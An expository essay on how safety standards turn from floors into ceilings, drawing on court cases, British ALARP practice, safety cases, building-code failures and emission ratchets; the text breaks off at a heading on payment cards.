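# How to keep safety and security standards from becoming ceilings: goal-based rules, ratchets, tiers, comply-or-explain and state-of-the-art duties

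## How a minimum standard becomes the most that firms do

Most safety standards are minimums. A legislature, an agency or an industry body writes down how strong a brake or how clean a kitchen has to be, and anyone may do better. The American car-safety statute of 1966, for example, defines a federal safety standard as a "minimum standard" of performance. Yet firms often do only what a standard requires. This matters most where techniques improve faster than the rules change. Frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, is such a field, and lawmakers have only recently begun to set binding minimums for it.

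### Floors, ceilings and three kinds of rule

A floor is the least that a standard or law requires, such as a building code's rule that every storey of a house must have one smoke alarm. A floor becomes a ceiling when, in practice, firms do no more than it requires. For example, every builder in a town might fit one alarm per storey and none might add a second outside the bedrooms, although a second costs little. Lawyers also use "ceiling" more strictly, for a legal limit on what a state or a court may demand of a firm.

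Rules differ in what they leave to the firm. For fire safety in a cinema, a prescriptive rule states the measure to take, such as hanging an exit sign of a given colour over each door. A goal-based rule states the result and leaves the means to the firm. For example, the owner must be able to empty the building within a set time, using any suitable mix of doors, stairs and staff. A management-based rule requires the owner to analyse how a fire could start and spread in that cinema, write a plan to address that risk and follow the plan.

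The literature uses these labels inconsistently. *Conceptual Framework for Regulatory Design*, a chapter by a National Academies committee on rules for dangerous industries, sorts rules by whether they command a means or an end, and by whether they address one contributor to a problem or the whole problem. The committee found "goal-based" and "performance-based" used as names for management-based rules, and it notes that a management-based rule is itself prescriptive in one sense, since it tells managers how to manage. It also counts tort liability, the duty to pay damages for harm wrongly caused, as a form of regulation. Building staff put out small signs beside a wet floor partly because somebody might slip and sue. Liability can require more of a firm than any written minimum does, so it matters a great deal how complying with the written rule affects that liability.

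### Four causes

The first cause is legal. A car maker that fits the brakes a standard requires can still lose a lawsuit if a jury decides that a careful maker would have fitted better ones, so it has a reason to fit them. Where compliance works as a defence, that reason disappears once the maker meets the standard. Some legal systems deliberately provide similar protection through a presumption of conformity, under which a firm that follows a recognised standard is presumed to meet the law.

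Buyers can have the same effect without legal rules. A certificate shows a customer that a product passed, but not by how much. In *Are Coarse Ratings Fine*, a study of car crashworthiness ratings, Liu, Ranjan and Shiller (2020) observe that many rating organisations deliberately coarsen what they publish, for example by awarding a badge instead of a continuous score. A car far above the threshold then gets the same badge as one that barely passed, and products tend to cluster just above the threshold, a pattern known as bunching. Managers can also come to think of compliance as pass or fail. Bird and Park (2017), in *Turning Corporate Compliance into Competitive Advantage*, blame a "static and binary view of compliance" for holding back both firms and regulators.

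Compliance also takes money that firms could have spent on safety. Bird and Park describe firms that put a great deal of money, staff and attention into meeting their legal obligations while compliance failures still multiply. The Mercatus Center, a think tank critical of regulation, goes further and argues that complex rules make people less safe, because firms turn from improving safety to avoiding sanctions. How much compliance displaces safety work depends on whether the safety budget is fixed. Protection suffers if the engineers who would have tested a better valve spend the month documenting the required one, but if the firm hires extra staff for the documents, it loses profit and can still test the valve. The National Academies committee expects small firms to have the most difficulty, at least under management-based rules, since they may have to hire or train people to do the analysis.

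Finally, the wording of a rule becomes outdated. The committee notes that prescriptive rules leave industry little room to respond even when better methods exist or may soon exist. The problem gets worse when firms delay improvements in case the rules change. Another Mercatus Center text gives the example of a nuclear plant that puts off a new safety system because the regulator might later specify a different one.

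A 1994 federal car safety rule shows how a standard can age. It set a minimum level of protection in side-impact crashes and tested it with a single dummy, built to the measurements of an average man of the mid-1960s, about 5 feet 8 inches tall and 170 pounds. Safety officials have known for forty years that male and female bodies respond differently in a crash, according to the UCLA Anderson Review's *In Car Safety, Why Some Companies Merely Meet a Standard*. But the Transportation Department approved a female-like dummy only in November 2025, and it remains unclear how widely testers will use it.

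### Two firms and one standard

A small invented example shows how a floor can lower the average. Let e stand for the level of safety that a firm chooses, and suppose that two firms gain from safety, after paying for it, as follows:

- Firm A gains 4e − e²/2. One more unit of safety is worth 4 − e to it, so it stops at e = 4.
- Firm B gains 9e − e²/2. One more unit is worth 9 − e to it, so it stops at e = 9.

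Firm B might have a famous brand to protect, or customers who would sue. If the government sets a standard of 6, Firm A would earn 8 by staying at 4 and 6 by complying, so any expected fine above 2 would make it comply. Firm B already exceeds the standard and has no reason to change as long as its gains stay the same.

Now suppose that once a firm complies, each further unit of safety is worth 4 less to it than it otherwise would be, because compliance already protects the firm in court or because buyers see only whether it passed. Beyond the required level of 6, one more unit is then worth 5 − e to Firm B. At e = 6 that is −1, so Firm B stops at 6.

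| | Firm A | Firm B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No standard | 4 | 9 | 6.5 |
| Standard of 6, gains unchanged | 6 | 9 | 7.5 |
| Standard of 6, gain beyond it cut by 4 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

The result depends on the assumption that the standard reduces what the better firm gains by exceeding it. Without that reduction, the same standard raises the average by one unit. If the reduction, c, is less than 3, Firm B settles at 9 − c, which is above the standard, and if c is 3 or more, it drops to 6. The average ends up lower than it was with no standard whenever c is greater than 2. A minimum therefore raises the average as long as better firms keep most of their reasons for exceeding it.

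The example also shows what happens as a standard ages. If technique improves so that every unit of safety is worth 1 more to both firms, they would now choose 5 and 10 without the standard. With the standard still at 6 and the cut still at 4, one more unit beyond 6 is worth 6 − e to Firm B, which is zero at e = 6. Both firms stay where they were, so the standard still acts as a ceiling, even though Firm B would have chosen a higher level than before without it.

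### Geier, Wyeth and Williamson

The United States Supreme Court faced a legal version of this problem in *Geier v. American Honda* (2000). The 1984 version of Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 208 required car makers to phase in passive restraints, such as airbags or automatic seatbelts, which protect people without any action on their part. Makers had to fit them in 10% of their 1987 cars, 25% of 1988 models, 40% of 1989 models and every car built after 1 September 1989. Honda met the 10% requirement with other models. Alexis Geier's 1987 Accord had only manual belts, and she was wearing them when she hit a tree in 1992 and was seriously injured. She and her parents sued Honda, arguing that a careful maker would have given the car a driver's airbag.

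The 1966 statute barred states from setting any car-safety standard that differed from the federal one, but its saving clause provided that compliance with a federal standard "does not exempt any person from any liability under common law", the judge-made law that includes most of tort. The Court accepted that the saving clause preserved lawsuits where a federal standard sets only a floor. As an example, the government said the federal brake standard would not block a claim that a car should have had antilock brakes.

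The Court held by five votes to four, however, that Standard 208 was more than a minimum. The Department of Transportation had wanted a mix of devices, introduced gradually. It feared a public backlash like the one against the ignition interlock of the early 1970s, which stopped a car from starting until the occupants buckled up and was so unpopular that Congress intervened in 1974. Airbags would add about $320 to the price of a car and could injure children. The Justice Department's *Geier v. American Honda* brief took the same position and supported Honda on the result. The majority reasoned that a state-law duty to fit airbags in all such cars would have defeated the mix, so federal law pre-empted the Geiers' claim, meaning that it displaced the state law they relied on.

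Justice Stevens, for the four dissenters, thought that lawsuits would not have frustrated the department's aims at all. The standard even encouraged airbags by counting each car that had them as one and a half cars towards the quota. The majority replied that the department had no need to cap airbags, because the real danger was that makers would install too few. Under an earlier version of the standard, makers had planned to use cheap automatic belts more than 99% of the time. That reply is hard to reconcile with the result, since a lawsuit demanding airbags would have helped to reduce that danger. The remaining reason for blocking such lawsuits is the fear of a backlash. At least for Geier's car, a jury could not require more than the federal percentage on the general ground that a safe car needs an airbag.

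Nine years later, the Supreme Court reached the opposite result in *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009). Diana Levine lost her forearm to gangrene after a clinician injected Wyeth's anti-nausea drug Phenergan by a method that let it enter an artery. Wyeth argued that the Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) approval of the drug's label set both a floor and a ceiling, so no jury could find the warning inadequate. The FDA had taken the same position in 2006. The Court rejected it and upheld a Vermont jury's verdict for Levine, because FDA rules let a maker strengthen a warning without waiting for permission and the maker remained responsible for its label at all times.

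The record in *Wyeth* shows how an approved drug label can go unchanged. Levine's lawyers presented evidence of at least 20 earlier amputations. In 1988 Wyeth submitted new wording on arterial injection that the FDA had proposed. The FDA never responded, and in 1996 it told the company to keep the existing wording. The Court observed that the FDA had limited resources to monitor 11,000 drugs, and that lawsuits uncover hazards and give manufacturers a reason to disclose them promptly.

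In *Williamson v. Mazda Motor of America, Inc.* (2011), the Supreme Court considered a later version of Standard 208. Thanh Williamson died in a minivan's rear aisle seat that had only a lap belt; two relatives wearing lap-and-shoulder belts survived the same crash. The standard let makers choose either belt for such seats. This time the Court found that the department had allowed the choice mainly because it judged that lap-and-shoulder belts were not worth their cost in those seats, and that it did not want to preserve variety for its own sake. The justices noted that most federal safety rules rest on some judgement about cost, and that treating each one as a bar on lawsuits would turn them all into maximums. No justice dissented. SCOTUSblog, a site that reports on the Court, read the decision as confining *Geier* to rules whose record shows a significant commitment to manufacturer choice.

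Justice Thomas agreed with the outcome but not with the majority's reasoning. He wrote that both cases concerned a choice that the same standard gave to makers, and that the only difference was the majority's "psychoanalysis" of the regulators. His point matters to anyone who designs a standard, because a firm cannot tell from a rule's wording whether it is a floor or a ceiling and has to look at the explanations the agency gave at the time. An agency that wants to allow stronger demands than its minimum would do well to say so when it issues the rule, because, as *Wyeth* showed, a later change of mind may carry little legal weight.

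### The case for plain minimums

A plain minimum can still be a good rule, first because it gives firms certainty. *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation* (Schwartzstein and Shleifer, 2013) argues that because courts make mistakes, firms can't be sure what a lawsuit will cost them, and this risk discourages them from entering a market or trying something new. Where society gains more from the activity than the firm does, society can benefit from setting a safety standard in advance and letting compliance reduce the penalty or, in some situations, rule out liability altogether. This is the same shield that pulled Firm B down to 6 in the two-firm example, but that example holds the number of firms fixed. If fear of lawsuits would have kept Firm B out of business, its preference for 9 would not have made anyone safer.

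Compliance with prescriptive rules is also easy to check, because an inspector can see whether the required valve is there. The National Academies committee credits these rules with clear instructions that regulators can easily monitor, whereas a rule about results may require costly measurement, and a rule about management requires officials with the expertise to judge each firm's plan.

A minimum standard can reduce accidents even when it lowers average safety, because it raises the worst firms and the first steps in safety often prevent more harm than the last ones. Suppose that each firm in the example causes 36/e accidents a year. With no standard, Firm A causes 9 and Firm B causes 4, for a total of 13. With a standard that brings both to 6, they cause 12 in total, although average safety is lower.

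Data from real crashes support part of this. Deaths from side-impact collisions in the United States fell by 44% after a 1994 rule on side-impact protection. Jane Wu, a business scholar at UCLA, examined more than 29,000 crashes between 1991 and 2007 for *Measurement for Dummies* (2025), a study of how car makers responded to the rule. The risk of death fell by about 72% for people built like the test dummy and by about 41% for everyone else. Better roads or medical care could explain some of both declines, but probably not the gap between them.

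To find which makers had gone further than the test, Wu then looked for two traits, a habit of acting on safety defects before the government ordered a recall and patents that drew on the science of measurement. Makers with both cut deaths by about 54% across all body sizes. Makers with neither cut them by about 63% for dummy-sized people, but she found no statistically significant gain for other people. Some makers, then, went beyond the rule while others did only what it tested, and even the second group improved protection for dummy-sized people. That group failed to extend protection to other passengers, whereas Firm B took existing protection away, and Wu's results do not establish that any maker did that.

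In the opinion piece *Compliance is the minimum or the “floor”*, safety auditor Wayne Pardy questions the idea that compliance is only a minimum. He knows of no research showing that firms that see it this way have fewer accidents, and he says clients who boasted of exceeding the law invariably overestimated how well they met it. His warning about such boasts is useful. His wider argument, that nearly all safety work is compliance work, is strongest under modern workplace laws that require employers to take all reasonable precautions. Firms can do little beyond so broad a duty, but they can go much further than a rule that names one dummy or one kind of belt.

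### Five devices, five questions

Lawmakers and standards bodies have tried five ways to keep the benefits of a minimum standard without letting it become a ceiling. Goal-based rules set the required result and let a firm adopt a better method without waiting for the rule to be rewritten. Ratchets tighten a requirement on a schedule or when a specified condition is met. State-of-the-art duties tie the requirement to the advanced knowledge and techniques of the time, and each law sets how advanced these must be. Tiers divide requirements or achievements into levels, so that a firm above the minimum still has something to aim for. Comply or explain requires a firm to follow a code's provisions or publish its reasons for departing from them.

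The devices address different causes, so one that deals with a particular cause may have no effect on another. For instance, a requirement that tightens every five years deals with ageing but doesn't help a buyer who sees only a pass mark. Five questions show how the devices differ: what raises the standard, who decides that it has risen, what a firm gains by exceeding it, how compliance is checked, and how the device fails.

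## Goals in place of detailed rules, 1932 to 2018

A goal-based rule names no method that could become outdated. Courts used this kind of open standard long before regulators did, because negligence law requires only that people take reasonable care. But courts had to decide whether an industry's usual practices determine what counts as reasonable care. If they do, no one in an industry is at fault for neglecting a precaution that the whole industry neglects.

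In March 1928 two tugs, the *Montrose* and the *T. J. Hooper*, were towing coal barges from Virginia to New York when a gale caught them off New Jersey and two of the barges sank. Neither tug had a working radio receiver. The trial judge found that with radios the crews would have heard a warning in time to shelter behind the Delaware Breakwater, which they had passed in fair weather. Only one coastal line supplied its tugs with radios at the time, so the tugs' owner had done what nearly all its competitors did. In the Second Circuit's *The T. J. Hooper* (1932), Judge Learned Hand still held the tugs unseaworthy. He accepted that careful practice is usually common practice, but wrote that a whole trade "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices" and that courts have the last word on what care requires. Go Syfert's *The Tj Hooper, 60 F.2d 737 (2d Cir. 1932)* lists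 later decisions that cite the case, including some from 1999 and 2000 that quoted the passage in disputes over a train derailment and a temperature-sensitive shipment.

The decision gives firms a reason to look beyond their competitors, because matching them is no defence. But the owner learned only after the barges had sunk that a tug needs a radio. The National Academies committee on high-hazard industries doubts that such liability is enough alone, since firms may believe that no accident will happen, or may know that bankruptcy would limit what they pay.

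### From the coal mines to the 1974 Act

Britain's Coal Mines Act 1911 set an open standard for mine safety. It required owners to make the roof and sides of every underground road secure, and an owner who failed could escape liability only by proving that it had not been "reasonably practicable" to do better. In *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), the Court of Appeal found for the widow of a miner killed when the unsupported side of such a road fell on him. As CASCAIDr's *Edwards v National Coal Board [1949] 1 All ER 743 (CA)* (2017) summarises the judgment, "reasonably practicable" is a narrower term than "physically possible", and the owner must weigh the risk against the money, time or trouble needed to avert it. The owner is excused only if that sacrifice is grossly disproportionate to the risk, so a small excess is no defence. The owner, who knows the mine, also has to produce the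 figures.

Parliament extended the test to nearly every workplace in 1974. Two years earlier, a committee under Lord Robens, a former chairman of the National Coal Board, had reported on safety law, which then consisted of nine groups of statutes and nearly 500 sets of regulations. The committee thought there were too many detailed rules for officials to keep up to date, and that their number encouraged managers and workers to see safety as the inspectors' business. It recommended a single Act with a few general duties, supported by codes of practice.

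Under the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, every employer must ensure the health, safety and welfare of its employees "so far as is reasonably practicable". An employer on trial still has to prove that it could not reasonably have done more. Most of the Act's duties are qualified by the same phrase. *Reasonably practicable*, a textbook chapter, notes that the older cases still influence how lawyers understand it.

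### How the test works

The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the regulator that enforces the Act, values the phrase because it allows goals in place of prescription. In HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"*, whose title abbreviates "as low as reasonably practicable", the regulator admits the price of that flexibility, which is that both firms and inspectors have to exercise judgement. HSE has set out for its inspectors how to exercise it. The steps are roughly these:

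1. The firm lists the foreseeable hazards that it can control or whose effects it can limit. It assesses the risk to a hypothetical person, such as the worker most exposed.
2. Starting from the present situation, it estimates how far each possible measure would reduce the risk. For a new plant, the starting point is a design that already follows good practice.
3. It adds up the sacrifice, including installation, maintenance and lost production, and subtracts any savings. Its own ability to pay does not count, so a struggling firm owes the same protection as a rich one.
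4. It compares the two and may reject a measure only if the sacrifice is grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. The greater the risk, the larger the disproportion has to be. HSE has no formula for how large.
5. Among the measures that remain, it chooses the option that leaves the least risk, even if another would be much cheaper.

Britain's rail regulator, the Office of Rail and Road (ORR), requires a firm to weigh the cost of a guard on one machine against the risk from that machine. If the firm owns a hundred similar machines, it cannot multiply the cost by a hundred and then call the total disproportionate.

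These guidelines date from 2001. HSE (2025) has since put them under review but does not intend to change the principles of the risk framework they belong to.

### A calculation

HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* describes a chemical plant with 25 years left to run, where an explosion would kill 20 people and has a 1 in 100,000 chance of happening each year. How much must the company be willing to spend to eliminate the risk?

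The expected number of deaths over the life of the plant is 20 × 25 ÷ 100,000, or 0.005. HSE's *Appraisal values or 'unit costs'* puts the cost to society of one fatal injury at £2,264,000 in 2025 prices, of which £1,694,000 is for the lost life itself and the rest is for financial losses such as lost output. Removing the risk is therefore worth 0.005 × £2,264,000, or £11,320. An ordinary cost-benefit test would require the company to spend no more than that. The gross-disproportion test multiplies the benefit by a factor, which HSE thinks is unlikely to be above 10 for this plant. With a factor of 10, the company has to spend up to £113,200.

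The checklist's own version adds injuries and uses a 2003 value of £1,336,800 for each death, giving a benefit of £9,283 and a limit of about £93,000.

Suppose the company has understated the likelihood of the explosion, and the true rate is 3 in 100,000. The benefit then triples to £33,960 and the limit rises to £339,600.

| Cost of removing the risk | Cost ÷ benefit at 1 in 100,000 | Cost ÷ benefit at 3 in 100,000 |
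|---|---|---|
| £100,000 | 8.8 (required) | 2.9 (required) |
| £200,000 | 17.7 (not required) | 5.9 (required) |

An error of this size is ordinary. HSE warns that some inputs may be uncertain by a factor of three or more, and it expects firms to use cautious figures or justify the ones they use. It also tells them to leave out the cost of "gold plating", so that a firm cannot reject a simple valve because a luxury one would be too expensive.

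Under a goal-based rule, the standard can rise without a change in the law. In this calculation, if the price of the safer equipment falls from £200,000 to £100,000, the company has to buy it. The same happens if research finds that explosions are more frequent than engineers had thought. In the earlier two-firm example, the legal standard stayed at 6 while technique improved, but under a goal-based rule it would have risen. Beyond the limit, however, the law neither requires nor rewards further safety measures. The firm that pays for the equipment also makes the first estimate of the risk.

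### When good practice becomes the starting point

Most firms never do this calculation. HSE decides the great majority of cases by asking whether the firm follows good practice. HSE's *Assessing compliance with the law in individual cases* (2003) defines good practice as a standard that the regulator has recognised as satisfying the law when a firm applies it properly. Good practice may come from HSE's own guidance, a standards body, a trade association or a well-established unwritten custom. An Approved Code of Practice has a special status. A firm that follows it has done enough on the matters it covers, and a court will convict a firm that ignored it unless the firm can show that it complied with the law in some other way.

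Suppose a few factories fit their metal presses with a light beam that stops the machine when a hand breaks it. At first this is best practice, a term HSE usually applies to protection above the legal minimum. The beams get cheaper, more factories buy them, and HSE recognises them as good practice. From then on, a factory that installs a new press must fit the beam or something at least as effective, and HSE will not accept a cost-benefit calculation as a reason for refusing. A press with a beam becomes the starting point for deciding what else is reasonably practicable. Owners of old presses must check whether they can bring them up to the new standard, and do so where reasonably practicable.

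This process raises minimum standards without legislation, and it is probably the best feature of the British system. But a factory that copies recognised practice no longer needs to work out risks and costs for itself, although HSE insists that the legal duty remains. In a leaflet, of which the Police Federation holds a copy, the former Health and Safety Commission told employers that following official guidance is "normally enough to comply with the law", so a busy manager might understandably look no further.

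HSE tells inspectors that a practice may fall short of the law even if the whole industry follows it, a point similar to Judge Hand's in 1932. It also tells them that new technology may make a higher standard reasonably practicable. For major hazards, the HSE paper *HID's approach to ALARP decisions* describes good practice as "the minimum compliance standard".

English courts have been more forgiving. The UK Supreme Court's *Baker v Quantum Clothing Group Limited* (2011) concerned a woman who started work in a Nottinghamshire knitting factory in 1971, aged 15, and lost some of her hearing after 18 years in noise of about 85 decibels. A government code of 1972 had set the limit at 90 decibels over an eight-hour day. The energy of a sound doubles with every three decibels, so 90 decibels carries about three times as much energy as 85. The limit was not considered harmless. The researchers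 behind the code had written that it depended on how much risk one was prepared to accept, and a government booklet of 1971 encouraged employers to go lower if possible, to protect the minority with sensitive ears.

The justices held, by three votes to two, that an average employer could rely on the code until the late 1980s, when a European proposal for a lower limit became widely known. Such employers were not liable before 1 January 1990, when new noise regulations took effect. Compliance with the code also satisfied the Factories Act 1961, which required employers to keep workplaces safe "so far as is reasonably practicable". The dissenters thought that employers should have seen the risk from material available by 1976 and could have provided ear protection at modest cost. For almost 18 years, the law therefore required an average firm to do no more than meet a figure in the code, although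 the duty itself contained no figure.

Two other companies in the case belonged to large groups and understood the risk by the beginning of 1983. According to the UK Supreme Court, they were potentially liable from 1985, five years before the average employer. This follows from a long-standing test that requires employers who know more than average to take more than average precautions. The test prevents an expert firm from relying on an outdated code, but it also gives firms a reason not to become experts. To limit that effect, the test also requires every employer to keep reasonably abreast of new knowledge. It is doubtful how much this helps, since one of the judgments the court relied on warned against blaming an employer "for not ploughing a lone furrow".

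### Safety cases

Copying good practice doesn't work for an installation with few others like it. On 6 July 1988 explosions and fire destroyed Piper Alpha, an oil platform in the North Sea, and killed 167 men. The night shift had started a pump without knowing that colleagues had removed its safety valve for maintenance. The accident also depended on how the crew handed over work, where the control room stood and whether neighbouring platforms stopped pumping, so no single missing device explains it. Lord Cullen, who led the public inquiry, reported in 1990 that many offshore regulations imposed solutions instead of objectives and had fallen behind the technology. He recommended that every operator submit a safety case, which is an argument, supported by evidence, that its installation is safe enough. Regulations of 1992 made this compulsory.

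An operator has to identify the ways a major accident could happen, estimate how likely and how severe each would be, and show that its controls reduce the risk as low as is reasonably practicable. The operator also describes the management system that will keep those controls working. HSE examines the safety case before the installation may operate and can reject it. The operator bears the same burden of proof as the Coal Board did in *Edwards*, but has to meet it in advance rather than after a death.

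The National Academies' *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries* (2018) describes what goal-based regulation requires of a regulator. HSE's staff spend days on an installation, talking to workers and managers and watching how they work. If practice departs from the safety case, they usually discuss remedies with the operator before imposing sanctions. Britain and Norway have relatively large inspectorates for fewer than 500 offshore facilities between them. The United States has about 125 inspectors for more than 2,000 facilities, and they make over 20,000 inspections a year, largely with checklists.

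Nobody can say with much confidence how many lives the British regime has saved, because all the installations came under it at about the same time, leaving no group without safety cases for comparison.

A safety case can also be worthless. On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. The defence company BAE Systems had prepared the aircraft's safety case for the Ministry of Defence. Charles Haddon-Cave, the barrister who reviewed the accident, reported in 2009 that the safety case had missed the danger that probably destroyed the aircraft, fuel reaching a very hot pipe. BAE had left about 40% of the hazards open and about 30% unclassified, yet the ministry's team and its independent adviser, the company QinetiQ, accepted the work.

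Haddon-Cave blamed an assumption that the Nimrod must be safe because it had flown for 30 years. People who start from that conclusion will collect evidence for it, and may produce a thick file that is useless. He still wanted to keep the method, but with much shorter documents written by people who know the equipment. He proposed calling them "risk cases" so that their authors would look for danger.

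### Planning laws and a six-year effect

Safety cases are one kind of management-based rule, and the safety frameworks that AI developers have written for themselves since 2023 rest on the same idea. The best-known measurement of what such a rule achieves comes from American pollution law. Fourteen states had passed laws requiring factories that used toxic chemicals to study their processes and plan how to use or release less. The laws did not set how much factories had to cut.

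Lori Bennear, an environmental economist, tested the effect in *Are Management-Based Regulations Effective?* (2007). She used reports to the federal register of toxic releases from about 31,000 manufacturing plants to compare how releases changed in plants with and without a planning duty. Plants with the duty cut their releases by about 30% more, and were also more likely to report changes that prevented pollution at its source. Because she compared changes, fixed differences between plants, such as some having always been cleaner, do not affect the result. But the states that passed these laws may also have been doing other things to reduce pollution, which could explain some or all of the difference. The plants also reported their own data, which count pounds of chemicals because they are easier to measure than the harm they cause.

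The effect disappeared after about six years. One plausible reason is that a first analysis finds the cheap improvements, such as fixing a leaking tank or dropping an unnecessary solvent, and the next one finds fewer. Another is that managers learn to produce a plan without much thought. Either way, the duty to plan acted as a ceiling, because it produced a real improvement but did not keep producing more.

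### Leaky buildings and Grenfell Tower

New Zealand adopted a goal-based building code in the early 1990s. The code required, for example, that roofs and outside walls keep out water that could cause damage, but it let designers choose how. Builders took up a fashionable style with flat, plaster-like cladding and little or no roof overhang, often over untreated timber frames. Rain got behind the cladding and could not drain away, so the frames rotted. In 2009 the accountants PricewaterhouseCoopers estimated for the government that about 42,000 homes were affected, at a cost of NZ$11.3 billion.

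The political scientist Peter May described the early part of this story in *Performance-Based Regulation and Regulatory Regimes* (2003), where his main concern was accountability. Under a goal-based code, somebody has to predict whether an unfamiliar wall will stay dry for decades, and somebody has to answer for a wrong prediction. The National Academies committee concludes from his study that the standards were so vague that regulators could hardly ensure performance. The study covers only one country, and the goal-based code can't fairly be blamed for all of the damage, because New Zealand had also allowed private firms to certify buildings and builders to use untreated timber.

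In England the problem was the official guidance on how to meet the goals. The Building Regulations required that external walls "adequately resist the spread of fire", and the guidance suggested ways to achieve this. On 14 June 2017 fire climbed the new cladding of Grenfell Tower, a block of flats in London, and killed 72 people. *Building a Safer Future* (2018), a review of the system by Dame Judith Hackitt, a former chair of HSE, found that people in the industry commonly called the guidance "the regulations", that many had not read it or had misunderstood it, and that some exploited its ambiguities to build as cheaply as possible. Designers who check only whether a panel fits a category in the guidance may overlook whether the wall will burn.

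The public inquiry concluded in 2019 that the walls of Grenfell Tower had not met the requirement to resist fire. The law therefore already prohibited such walls, but the people responsible for applying it did not notice or did not act. Hackitt kept the goal-based approach and recommended safety cases for tall residential buildings, to be examined by a stronger regulator. The government went further and, before the end of 2018, introduced a prescriptive rule banning combustible materials in the outside walls of new high-rise flats.

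### Which rule suits which problem

The National Academies committee compared pipeline and offshore regulation in the United States, Canada, Britain and Norway. Its comparison shows why regulators mix detailed rules with goals, though it did not measure which approach saves more lives. External corrosion of steel pipes is a well-understood problem with a trusted remedy, a weak electric current through the pipe, so American and Canadian regulators require it. Pressure is measurable and depends on several design choices, so the American pipeline regulator provides a formula for the safe maximum and lets the designer choose the steel and wall thickness. Damage by excavators and ploughs varies with the place, so the same regulator requires every operator to join a telephone warning service and write its own prevention plan.

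Management-based rules suit hazards with many interacting causes, in industries whose firms differ widely, but they depend on firms being capable. When the American pipeline regulator extended its planning requirements to local gas networks, hundreds of small utilities had to comply. Many complained that they lacked the engineers, and they preferred prescriptive rules that told them what to do. The regulator had expected the industry to learn to model risk. This took longer than planned, so the regulator had to build up its own expertise and help write planning software for small firms.

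A goal can also leave less freedom than its wording suggests. American limits on vehicle exhaust let makers use any technique, but when the Environmental Protection Agency cut one limit by nearly 90% in 2007, most engine makers had to fit catalytic converters because nothing else could meet it at the time. They could still switch to something better later, which a rule requiring converters would have prevented.

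Firms may also aim at the test instead of the purpose. A package can pass a child-resistance test and be very hard for adults to open. Some car makers similarly designed for the single dummy in the 1994 side-impact rule, although the rule let them protect passengers in any way they liked. A goal that regulators define through a single measurement can become a ceiling as easily as a list of required parts can.

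### Can an open goal become a ceiling?

Supporters of broad goals can answer that such a measurement is too narrow to count as a broad goal. The text of a duty to reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable sets no number at which a firm may stop, but firms rarely work from the text. They want to know in advance what will satisfy an inspector, and small firms in particular ask for instructions. The American pipeline regulator answered complaints about ambiguity by making its planning rules more prescriptive. Once such instructions exist, following them is easy and safe for a manager, while departing from them requires an argument that may fail. The knitting mills show how long the result can last. At least for an average employer, the code of 1972 was in effect a ceiling.

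The other weakness is the need for inspectors who can judge an argument. Canada's energy regulator may need nearly a year to audit one operator's management system with the staff it has. The American pipeline agency has trouble hiring and keeping qualified people, partly because industry pays better, and it depends on state inspectors who are used to checklists. A regulator in that position is likely to accept a plan because it has all the right headings, as the Ministry of Defence did with the Nimrod.

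Defenders of goals have a good reply to both points. Detailed rules need upkeep too, and Robens and Cullen both found that officials had not kept them up to date. Guidance is at least easier to revise than legislation, and because it is not the whole duty, a firm may adopt a better method at once. A court or inspector may also require more than the guidance does, as happened to the better-informed companies in *Baker*. HSE and its Norwegian counterpart keep their management-based rules short because they fear that detailed instructions would make operators less willing to take responsibility for safety. On this view, the failures in New Zealand and at Grenfell Tower came from poor competence and enforcement, and a prescriptive rule applied by the same people would have failed too.

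The last claim is only partly convincing, because prescriptive rules need less competence. An inspector who couldn't predict how a wall would behave in a fire can still read on a label that the panel is combustible. The argument about upkeep is stronger, but it depends on somebody revising the guidance. The 1974 Act allows HSE to revise its codes from time to time but sets no deadline for doing so.

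## Requirements built to tighten over time, 1970 to 2026

A ratchet supplies the deadline that the 1974 Act lacks. Some lawmakers write stricter levels and their dates into the law from the start. Others tie the requirement to what the best firms already achieve, so that it can rise as they improve. Still others forbid regulators to weaken a requirement once they have set it, though this does not make it stricter.

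### Dates fixed in advance

At the end of 1970 Congress ordered car makers to cut carbon monoxide and hydrocarbon emissions from new cars by 90% by the 1975 model year, and nitrogen oxides by 90% a year later. No production car could meet these limits at the time. Requiring firms to develop technology they do not yet have is called technology forcing. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) works under a more cautious version today. EPA says it may set vehicle standards that makers cannot meet immediately if present information shows that they will be able to meet them later.

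Carmakers asked for the one-year delay the law allowed, and EPA refused. In 1973 a federal appeals court told the agency to reconsider, partly because a mistaken refusal could have shut down much of the industry. EPA then granted the delay but set interim limits, which most carmakers met by fitting catalytic converters to their 1975 models. Congress allowed more time in 1974 and again in 1977, when it also loosened the eventual limit on nitrogen oxides from 0.4 grams per mile to 1. Carmakers met the revised limits in 1981, mostly with a converter that treats all three pollutants. The 0.4-gram limit took effect only with the 1994 models.

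*Implementing Technology-Forcing Policies* (David Gerard and Lester Lave, 2005) traces the development and adoption of the two converters. Gerard and Lave attribute the innovations largely to EPA's credibility, since makers and suppliers invested because they expected the agency to enforce strict limits. The study covers one industry and has no comparison group. Still, a converter costs money and does nothing for the driver, so it is hard to see why makers would have fitted one voluntarily.

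The size of the penalty may have made it less credible. The law allowed a fine of up to $10,000 per car, more than most cars then cost, so imposing it would have closed factories. The interim limits were credible because makers could meet them. Honda, then a small carmaker, also helped EPA by showing in late 1972 that its new engine passed the 1975 test without a converter. After that, the large makers could no longer argue that nobody could meet the 1975 limits.

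A schedule tightens a standard only until its last step. In 1975 Congress required passenger cars to average 27.5 miles per gallon by 1985, and the standard did not rise above that figure until the 2011 models. The economist Christopher Knittel estimated in *Automobiles on Steroids* (2011) that makers could have raised fuel economy by nearly 60% between 1980 and 2006 if they had kept weight and power at 1980 levels. Instead, they used most of the technical progress to make cars heavier and faster. Cheap petrol and buyers' tastes explain part of this, but the standard had also stopped rising.

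Emissions from new European cars fell in steps for a similar reason. The European Union (EU) required new cars to average 130 grams of carbon dioxide per kilometre by 2015, and carmakers met that target in 2013. The average rose from about 118 grams in 2016 to about 122 in 2019. A 95-gram target took effect in 2020, with a fine of €95 per car for each excess gram, and the average fell to about 108 within a year. Subsidies for electric cars contributed, but the timing suggests that carmakers had little interest in selling cleaner models until those sales counted towards the target.

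### Payment cards

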